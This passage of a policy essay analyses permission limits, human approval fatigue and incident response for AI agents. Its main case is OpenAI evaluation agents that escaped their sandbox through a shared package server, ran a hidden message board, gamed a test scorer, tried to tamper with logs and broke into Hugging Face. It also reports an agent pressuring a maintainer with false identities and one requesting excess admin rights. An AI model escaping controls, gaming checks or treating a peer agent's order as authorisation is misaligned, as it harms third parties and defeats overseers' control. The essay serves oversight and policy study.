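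### Useful agents need wide access

An agent with no permissions is safe but useless. Companies mostly buy agents to do things, and more valuable tasks tend to need more access.

The US government has found it hard to keep to low-risk uses. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the Department of War's classified networks and that its GenAI.mil platform has reached over 1.3 million users. Staff can use the platform to build agents that work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The NSA, which co-wrote the joint guidance, reportedly uses AI models to look for exploitable vulnerabilities. Few of these uses look low-risk and non-sensitive, though the agencies may have good reasons for them.

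Narrow limits also take a lot of work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure every new capability. Many programmers don't set narrow limits. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June nearly half of those who used its coding agent from the command line had written a rule that lets the agent run practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

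Agents can also request too much access. Anthropic describes an internal case in which its model had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check flagged the mismatch. A tired administrator might have granted the role, giving the agent broad rights even if the company had carefully limited its access at the start.

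### Routes that nobody foresaw

A limit works only if it covers the route an agent takes. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July 2026 got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier warning signs.

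Least privilege partly addresses this problem because defenders don't have to list every bad route. They list what the agent needs and refuse everything else. An agent could still exploit flaws in the software that enforces the limits, but defenders can look for and fix those in the usual way. It could also combine permitted actions in harmful ways, in which case there may be no software flaw to fix.

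Postponing one reboot is often sensible, but postponing twelve in a row amounts to switching off updates. A system that checks each postponement separately will allow all twelve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general problem that an action may not itself contain the information needed to judge it.

The joint guidance recognises this difficulty and recommends methods from safety engineering that examine a whole system, including the people in it, because risks often come from how the parts interact. An analyst using such a method would start with an outcome to avoid, such as a server going a month without patches, and work back to the ways it could happen. A rule based on that outcome, such as an alarm for any server more than 14 days behind, would catch both postponed reboots and disabled updates, but someone still has to think of the outcome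 first.

### Approving without looking

In principle, a person can supply the context that an automatic rule lacks. For example, an administrator who remembers last week's postponement may refuse this week's. The joint guidance therefore requires human approval before any high-impact action, but in practice people tend to approve almost everything.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to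 publicise the result, because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

Independent work suggests the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of approval requests in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

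The experiment most relevant to misalignment involved no attacker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

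People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven out-of-task actions. A second group had help from an AI reviewer, which referred all seven to them, and they approved 46%. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They mostly chose "ask", and approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. All three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

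The simulation lasted about 11 minutes with nothing real at stake, and some of the extra actions were helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, the AI reviewer identified every action that went too far, while people let almost half of them through.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected this. They argue that a person who has to approve every action ends up approving without checking, or loses out to a less careful competitor, and they prefer audits, monitoring and automatic stops. So the evidence counts more against the joint guidance, which depends on human approval for its most dangerous cases, than against the "normal technology" argument.

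One response is to replace the human approver with an automated reviewer. Anthropic studied sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. A model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical, but the difference is large. However, the reviewer is also a trained model and may share the agent's faults. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

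Asking people less often may work better. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans its agent submits for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people do read the plans. The company with the uptime agent could ask its administrator for approval once a week, instead of for each postponed reboot, and include a list of the servers behind on patches and how long each has waited.

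## Incident response when the AI system is the source of harm

When an AI agent gets past its limits, someone has to notice, stop the agent, repair the damage and decide whether to switch it back on. Security teams call this incident response. They developed it mainly for break-ins by outsiders, who everyone agrees should be removed. In 2026, several AI developers each found that the intruder was their own model, working on a task they had set.

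### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The best-documented case began with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI reports that before the incident its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that some tasks may have no known solution.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards on the models its customers use. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But the sandboxes could fetch software from a shared package server, and many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential. This server was the proxy through which the agents later escaped.

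Agents had been misusing that server since May. OpenAI's technical report describes a training task on 8 May that depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to get online through the server, failed, and left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By 26 May some agents were reaching the internet through it.

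A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points it had found and reported the flaw to the server's maker. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another flaw, got back online and built a new message board out of folder names.

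On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days agents combined the credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of the company's production workers, which process datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. It was only on 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own network, that OpenAI found stolen credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

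### What the agents were trying to achieve

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on the six days they spent at OpenAI studying the agents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI risk. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

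The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to figure out how ExploitGym's scorer worked. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating, but they kept going because some had read the public description of ExploitGym and told the others that the flag wouldn't be enough. The public version checks both that the agent found the right flag and that it used the intended flaw to get it. OpenAI's internal scorer didn't check the method, so the agents gained no extra score by breaking into another company's servers to meet that requirement.

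This complicates the advice to close loopholes in a reward, because a developer can fix the scorer it uses, but these agents were responding to one they had read about.

Nobody seems to think the agents meant harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do. Some agents declined to take part. One recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, a message it described as "authorization".

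OpenAI traces part of this to training. In a run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, OpenAI found that probing beyond the task's limits and unauthorised messages between agents became more common. Training had rewarded some of the probing, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later.

Outsiders have checked only part of this story. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the period from 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings and the training run rests largely on OpenAI's word. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

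### Other tests that reached the real world

Anthropic's incidents, which included the malicious PyPI package, had a simpler cause. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, attributes them mainly to operational failures. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models were told they were in an offline simulation.

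Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports on a cybersecurity challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents in July. AISI deliberately connected the agents to the internet, and some of the providers' safeguards were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in the real world. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The rate of about 8% is weak evidence about products on sale, which normally run with more safeguards.

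For each incident, it helps to separate the security failure from whatever would have been left without it.

| Incident | Conventional control that was missing or failed | What would remain if it had held |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Separate credentials, a package server with no route to the internet, monitoring of the evaluation, escalation of early alerts; at Hugging Face, secure handling of uploaded data | Models that cheat on tasks they can't solve, search for ways around limits and accept another agent's word as permission |
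| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Isolation from the internet | Possibly little, since the models had been told their surroundings were simulated |
| AISI's 122 runs | Internet restrictions and some safeguards, which the testers had deliberately left off | Agents that will deceive a stranger to complete a task |

The software view explains Anthropic's case well. A model that has been told a machine is simulated may be doing what its operator asked when it attacks that machine, and disconnecting the network would have prevented the harm. It remains unclear whether the models should have noticed that their targets were real and stopped attacking them.

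Conventional controls could also have prevented most or all of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors to better catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

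But the table's third column has entries for both OpenAI and AISI. If the sandbox had held, OpenAI's models would still have had these dispositions, and OpenAI might have had less reason to look for them. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

### Repairing the server and restarting the agents

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance. Plenty of evidence supports this. For example, an internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the board was.

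Between 5 and 7 July, OpenAI did much of what a company would do after an ordinary break-in. It isolated the damaged server, revoked credentials, blocked the known routes and restored the service. This might have delayed a human intruder, who would have had to start again from outside. But OpenAI put agents back inside the sandbox and gave them the same kind of task.

The repair was also limited because rebuilding the server erased the message board but couldn't remove a habit from the model's weights. The agents that recreated the board ran on a model that had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI believes that agents began communicating without permission as a generalisation from training in which they were allowed to work together.

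The problem involved more than one model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the message board and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server.

OpenAI's response after 19 July went much further. It stopped the evaluation, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked the sandboxes from the package server. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads of the internal model's family and locked up the models' weights, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It also stopped training and running models derived from the model mainly responsible.

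An ordinary incident plan doesn't include locking up the model's weights. Responders usually preserve a compromised server so that they can return it to service, but OpenAI treated the model as the thing to keep out. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had been in place on 27 June and the system had rated the alert that severe, the on-call staff would have had to establish that the alert was false to let the run continue.

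### From target to source

US agencies had long thought of an AI incident as something that happens to an AI system. For its 2024 tabletop exercise, CISA defined an AI incident by danger to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, other systems it enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. That definition would cover the damage to OpenAI's package server if the server counted as part of the AI system. It fits the intrusion into Hugging Face much less well, because those servers belonged to a different company.

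NIST took up the other direction at a workshop on 14 May 2026, two months before the breach. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories. "AI under attack" covers incidents that target the system, such as stealing a model or poisoning its data. "Misuse or malfunction" covers incidents in which the system is the source of harm. They listed reward hacking and specification gaming as malfunctions, along with hallucinations and sycophancy.

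That list put misalignment on NIST's agenda, but grouped it with different kinds of problems. A chatbot that invents a court case and an agent that breaks out of a sandbox call for different responders. The word "malfunction" is also as awkward here as it was in the 2024 Homeland Security guidelines.

Speakers summarised in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* disagreed about how much incident response had to change for AI. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline" but the same planning cycle with new assets and failure modes. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity also wanted to keep the cycle, but thought it fell short in four places. In Lambros's account, warning signs now appear in the model's reasoning. Responders have to contain an agent by limiting what it is authorised to do, because cutting off part of the network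 may not be enough. Recovery has to produce both a patch and evidence for those who oversee the system. Investigators can't reproduce events unless someone recorded the conditions beforehand.

The July incident supports Lambros on containment. The sandboxes were separate, but every agent with access to the package server could pass on what it had learned. Saul's confidence in the existing cycle seems more justified for attacks on models, which were most of his examples.

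NIST's report on the workshop, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, warned that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. NIST plans to revise its main incident guide to include a part on attacks, and may add another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants worried that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected services.

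NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026. It named the new category the "control incident", in which AI agents compromise their operator's explicit or implicit limits through significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. This reverses CISA's 2024 definition, under which an incident happened to the AI system rather than being caused by it.

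Suppose an agent emails a company's customer list to an outside address. If it was following an instruction planted in a document, the agencies count the action as instructed, and the company has a cybersecurity incident. If the agent did it to finish a task faster, the company may have a control incident. It may also have a cybersecurity incident if the list went to someone who shouldn't have it. The agencies also give examples that involve no hacking, such as making unauthorised payments or moving physical machinery.

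The July breach tests this definition differently from a planted sentence, because the agent that waited for "GO" was following an instruction from another of OpenAI's agents, not from the operator or an outside attacker. The action still seems to count as uninstructed. That is sensible, because otherwise two misaligned agents could make their actions count as instructed by giving each other orders.

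Anthropic's tests are harder to classify. The agencies mention exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as a possible control incident, and the open internet connection was such a misconfiguration. But if the operator had told a model to attack simulated machines, then the operator had directed the attack and was mistaken about the target.

A responder also can't know at the start which definition applies, because that depends on the cause, which may take weeks to find. The administrator who found the security updates switched off had the same problem. The older definition of a cybersecurity incident helps somewhat in the meantime, because it includes violations of security policy and acceptable-use rules without requiring an attacker.

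### The ten practices

The agencies arrange ten voluntary practices in five stages and build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and incident guide. They attach framework codes to many of the recommendations. Nine of the ten recommendations on technical controls refer to the framework, the incident guide or other existing guidance. The exception is that operators should give agents instructions that clearly state the scope of the task and any restrictions.

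Some recommendations that have a code are still new. For example, the recommendation to watch for channels through which an agent could copy its own weights has a code, but a plan for ordinary software would have no reason to mention it. The table therefore separates what a plan for ordinary software would normally contain from what the agencies add for AI agents. Its entries for the later stages draw on the summary in National Law Review.

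| Stage and practice | Inherited from ordinary incident response | New for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare: 1. Technical controls | Least privilege, restricted network access, a way to shut activity down quickly | Stating the task's limits to the agent, restricting messages between agents, blocking routes for copying weights |
| Prepare: 2. Readiness | Drills, severity criteria, outside audits | Criteria for control incidents and near-misses, risk assessment before a training run |
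| Detect: 3. Monitoring | Watching machines and networks, decoys that reveal an intruder | Watching the agent's reasoning and outputs |
| Detect: 4. Securing the monitors | Protecting logs, testing the monitors | Treating a model's output as a possible attack on its monitor |
| Respond: 5. Evidence | Tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs | Saving weights and training checkpoints, checking findings with models from another family |
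| Respond: 6. Shutdown | Revoking credentials, rebuilding damaged systems | Pausing similar agents, closing agents' hidden communication channels |
| Recover: 7. Restart | Clean rebuilds, patches, an after-action report | Replaying the agent's actions against the new controls, "training-safe recovery" |
| Report: 8. Affected parties | Notifying those whose systems were compromised | Sharing transcripts of what the agent did |
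| Report: 9. Government | Meeting legal reporting duties | Voluntary reports on control incidents and near-misses |
| Report: 10. The public | Public disclosure | Details of control incidents, where appropriate |

Much of the middle column would have helped OpenAI. The most useful additions are probably those that separate an agent from its copies and its monitors. Pausing similar agents on 27 June could have stopped what one agent had learned from spreading through the message board. Checking findings with another family of models reduces the risk that the investigating model has the same blind spots as the model under investigation. Critics had already pointed out this problem in Anthropic's audits.

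The agencies also tell operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". CISA's 2023 documents had attributed this behavior to attackers. An operator that follows the advice has to plan for its own model to behave like an attacker inside the test environment, even if it believes the model is well aligned.

Replaying the agent's actions before a restart is sensible, but like a regression test, it only shows whether a known sequence of actions is blocked, not what a model will try next. If OpenAI had replayed the June activity on 6 July, the repaired server would probably have blocked it and the test would have passed. The agents found a different flaw two days later.

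### Whether the practices reach the model itself

Nearly all of this advice concerns the model's surroundings. The item on training-safe recovery, which covers incidents during training, comes closest to correcting the model. The agencies ask developers to design recovery procedures that do not reinforce the behaviour behind the incident or make such behaviour harder to detect later.

A developer can reinforce harmful behavior without intending to. Suppose an agent in training breaks into the grading program and gives itself full marks. If the developer repairs the program but leaves that session in the training data with its high score, training will strengthen the behavior that caused the incident. The developer should remove the session or correct its score before training on that data.

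A subtler danger is that the response to an incident could make misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer trains the model to avoid whatever its monitor flagged, the model could learn not to break in, or it could learn to break in without writing anything in its reasoning that the monitor recognises. Either would reduce the number of alerts. The agencies deserve credit for including this warning, since an ordinary server doesn't change its behaviour in response to how its owner repairs it.

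Still, the advice covers what developers should avoid but gives no method for removing the disposition. Another item recommends rebuilding from "verified baselines", including the model's weights. This works if someone tampered with the weights, but if ordinary training produced the disposition, such as a habit of gaming tests, the verified copy has it too. The developer would need a baseline from before the habit formed, and might not know when that was.

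OpenAI's plans address the model more directly. It is training models to recognise broken or impossible tasks and then stop or ask for clarification, using graders that reward this. It is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original task when they encounter exposed credentials or persuasive peers. These plans target what went wrong in July, though OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different. Its later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it has not solved the general problem.

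METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The October practices call for developers to keep the weights, checkpoints and records, which makes such an investigation possible, and for voluntary reports to explain the agent's actions instead of only listing the damage. They don't call for developers to show that the cause is gone before restarting.

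This is a considerable change from 2023 for a document that CISA co-wrote. The agencies now recognise that an AI system can do harm without an attacker, and they tell developers to prepare for it. However, the practices are voluntary and are aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company that deploys the uptime agent may use the practices, but the agencies didn't write them with that company in mind.

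### The organisations on the receiving end

The Mitiga executive's main complaint in TechRadar is that the practices neglect the victims. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at over 80. About half the incidents reached an outside party, and he writes that none of these parties was training or evaluating an advanced agent at the time. The outside parties included Hugging Face, an Australian government health portal and the systems that installed Anthropic's malicious package.

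He also finds a gap in the monitoring advice, which covers the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. Records of those accounts are useful to a victim because the agent didn't write them and the victim already holds them. He wants each agent to have its own short-lived credentials, as the joint guidance of May 2026 also recommends. He adds that after an incident companies should revoke every permission the agent held, since stopping the program may leave a working token behind.

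His most persuasive point is about delay. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim that did so would have had six days to save its earliest evidence. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, by which time 90-day logs would have been deleted. An Anthropic model's fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

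Mitiga has a commercial interest in persuading companies to watch their own systems, and the complaint is a little unfair. The agencies do tell developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties it only passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. But that advice doesn't help victims if the developer ignores it or hasn't noticed the incident. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it four days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

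### Who has to report

The October practices create no duty to report. They include a reminder to meet existing legal obligations, including reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and a request for voluntary reports of control incidents to NIST and the NSA.

The main federal law on reporting to CISA, passed in 2022, directs the agency to require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The duty falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. If an agent breaks into a power company, the company may have to report it, but the law doesn't require the agent's developer to report merely because its model was the source. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment without compromising any system, the law may not require anyone to report it.

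Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, describes two bipartisan US House bills introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the incident. The FRONTIER Act would require advanced AI developers to report incidents, manage risks and undergo independent audits. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill that would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents.

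California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which the July breach did not. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs might qualify, but this is open to dispute.

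Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that strict duties could backfire, because companies might hide problems if reporting them automatically led to punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker prefers the model of product recalls, which combines voluntary action with regulation, because companies often find defects that customers and regulators can't see.

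How an AI incident should be reported depends largely on what the report is for. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety information. Under this distinction, a company could share early warnings in confidence and still have to report serious harm. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared AI with aviation and cybersecurity, then proposed both a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports.

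Early warnings matter especially for misalignment, because the same disposition may cause small failures before it causes a large one. The October practices define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Eurasia Review suggests that each report should record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects, so that countries can compare cases. The agent's failed attempt to get online on 8 May, nine weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would arguably have met the October definition, but under the voluntary system OpenAI could still have chosen not to report it.

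## Whether the security approach narrows AI safety

NIST and the NSA have asked companies for voluntary reports of control incidents, and what the agencies learn will depend on who reads the reports. Some people in AI safety worry that security agencies will treat misalignment as the kind of problem they already know how to handle, and neglect the aspects of it that don't fit.

### How an agency could narrow a problem

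A government agency has to show what it did with its money. Patches, advisories and publications are easy to count, and CISA's measures of success for its 2023 roadmap relied partly on such counts. An agency judged by such counts hires people who are good at producing them. When a new problem arises, those people describe it in terms they know and ask for money to solve it as described. Alignment research can lose its funding this way even if no one decides it is unimportant.

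Suppose such an agency receives a report about the uptime agent. An analyst records missing patches and excessive permissions, both real faults. The agency publishes an advisory on permissions for AI agents, and many organisations follow it. Nobody examines the reward that led the agent to avoid reboots, because nobody at the agency works on rewards. The next agent trained on that reward has tighter permissions but still avoids reboots.

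If security agencies do narrow AI safety in this way, we would expect their remits to leave out misalignment, little of their money to go to it, and their publications to be mainly about attackers. A security body that spends heavily on alignment would be evidence against this concern.

An office's name is poor evidence of whether the security approach narrows AI safety. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programmes will continue as before and that the new term doesn't change the rules on security and responsible use.

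An agency's narrow focus isn't necessarily a problem. CISA can reasonably concentrate on attackers if another public body studies why AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The worry is serious only if every organization with the money and access to study that question leaves it to someone else.

### What the UK institute kept

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out work on freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change, but also that a renewed focus would protect the public from people who use AI against them, a description that doesn't obviously cover misalignment.

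AISI continued to support alignment research anyway. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. Several governments, companies and charities contributed, and the grants run for more than a year, so the sum isn't a share of AISI's annual budget. It is still about $20 million, twice what the equivalent US institute receives in a year.

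AISI's publications are also evidence against the worry that the security approach narrows AI safety. AISI has studied sabotage, cheating on cybersecurity tasks and unauthorised actions on the internet, in each case examining what a model does without being asked to.

AISI hired alignment researchers while it was still called a safety institute. Its record suggests that a government can adopt the language of security without losing them. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agency that began by handling patches and advisories would ever hire them.

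### How the US institute's remit changed

The US institute started with a broader remit than it has now. The Biden administration set it up within NIST to work on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, one of the institute's two principles was that beneficial AI depends on AI safety.

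In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out a new remit. The centre's name changed again in autumn 2026, but the remit on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 version almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

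| Name | Risks in the stated remit | Annual allocation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (2024) | National security, public safety, individual rights | $10 million |
| CAISI (2025) | Risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | $10 million |
| CAISSI (2026) | The same as in 2025 | $10 million |

The figures for the first two years come from Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on a commercial website, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, the institute's budget stayed the same when the word "safety" was removed from its name, while its stated purpose became narrower and the systems it had to test became far more capable.

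The 2025 change therefore fits the worry that the security approach narrows AI safety, and the 2026 change is mostly a change of label. But the phrase "demonstrable risks" could still cover misalignment. In 2025 an official could have argued that nobody had demonstrated serious harm from a misaligned system. That argument is much harder to make after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The remit also tells the centre to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but only in the AI systems of adversaries. An American model that secretly misbehaves, unlike a Chinese one, has to qualify under a more general heading. This restriction makes sense if the danger is a foreign government tampering with a model, but it makes little sense for misalignment, because a developer in California can accidentally train a deceptive model as easily as one in Hangzhou.

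The centre replaced safety with economic and geopolitical goals as well as security. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Two were about security: deploying US AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The other three were helping the US economy adopt AI, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China.

NIST's consortium of outside organisations changed in a similar direction. It launched in 2024 alongside the AI Safety Institute and became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes its new priorities as building up AI evaluation, promoting American AI and investing in science that uses AI. One of its six task groups covers chemical and biological security, and none is specifically about misalignment, though the testing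 group will provide tools to check whether systems are good enough for their intended uses. It is hard to tell how much the consortium gave up because, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out, NIST never published records of its earlier meetings or accomplishments.

In the US, a new administration changed the institute's remit, and it wanted to promote American AI at least as much as to secure it. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The US case therefore doesn't follow the mechanism very closely, since security staff didn't gradually redefine the institute's work around what they could count.

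### Misalignment under a security heading

The centre has nevertheless worked on misalignment. Its researchers studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations to get higher scores, which is specification gaming. NIST presented this research under "Securing AI Agent Systems", next to a public consultation on agent security that drew about 400 submissions. One of the consultation's questions was about possible gaps in existing cybersecurity approaches when applied to agents.

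A defender of the security approach can fairly cite this as evidence that the label matters less than the work done under it. The centre's agreements with leading AI companies also give it privileged access to models before and after release, which it can use to study a model's goals as well as its resistance to attack.

But in March the centre's regular testing programme had four parts: general capabilities, national security risks, Chinese models, and how well agents resist attacks. Research on cheating was outside that programme. If the centre's budget shrank, that research would probably be easier to drop than the national security tests, which the White House's AI Action Plan called for.

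The centre may also be too weak to use its access well. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story published by La Nación in November 2026, reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A director lasted only days in April, his replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

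Sayash Kapoor, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. When an agent has to book a flight, evaluators have usually checked only whether it booked the right one. An agent could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass, and only someone who examined every step would notice. Completed bookings are easy to count, so a busy agency with few experts might well check only those.

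Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that the administration presents model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion, and that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy is also a problem when testing for misalignment, because a model's developer has a strong interest in a favourable result and outsiders can't challenge a test they haven't seen.

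CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to have three senior officials from the centre report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people expect the move to get the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It would also put a cybersecurity official in charge of part of the government's work on AI safety. People who think the security approach narrows AI safety worry about roughly this kind of change, though it is too early to know how he would direct that work.

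### CISA's alert of November 2026

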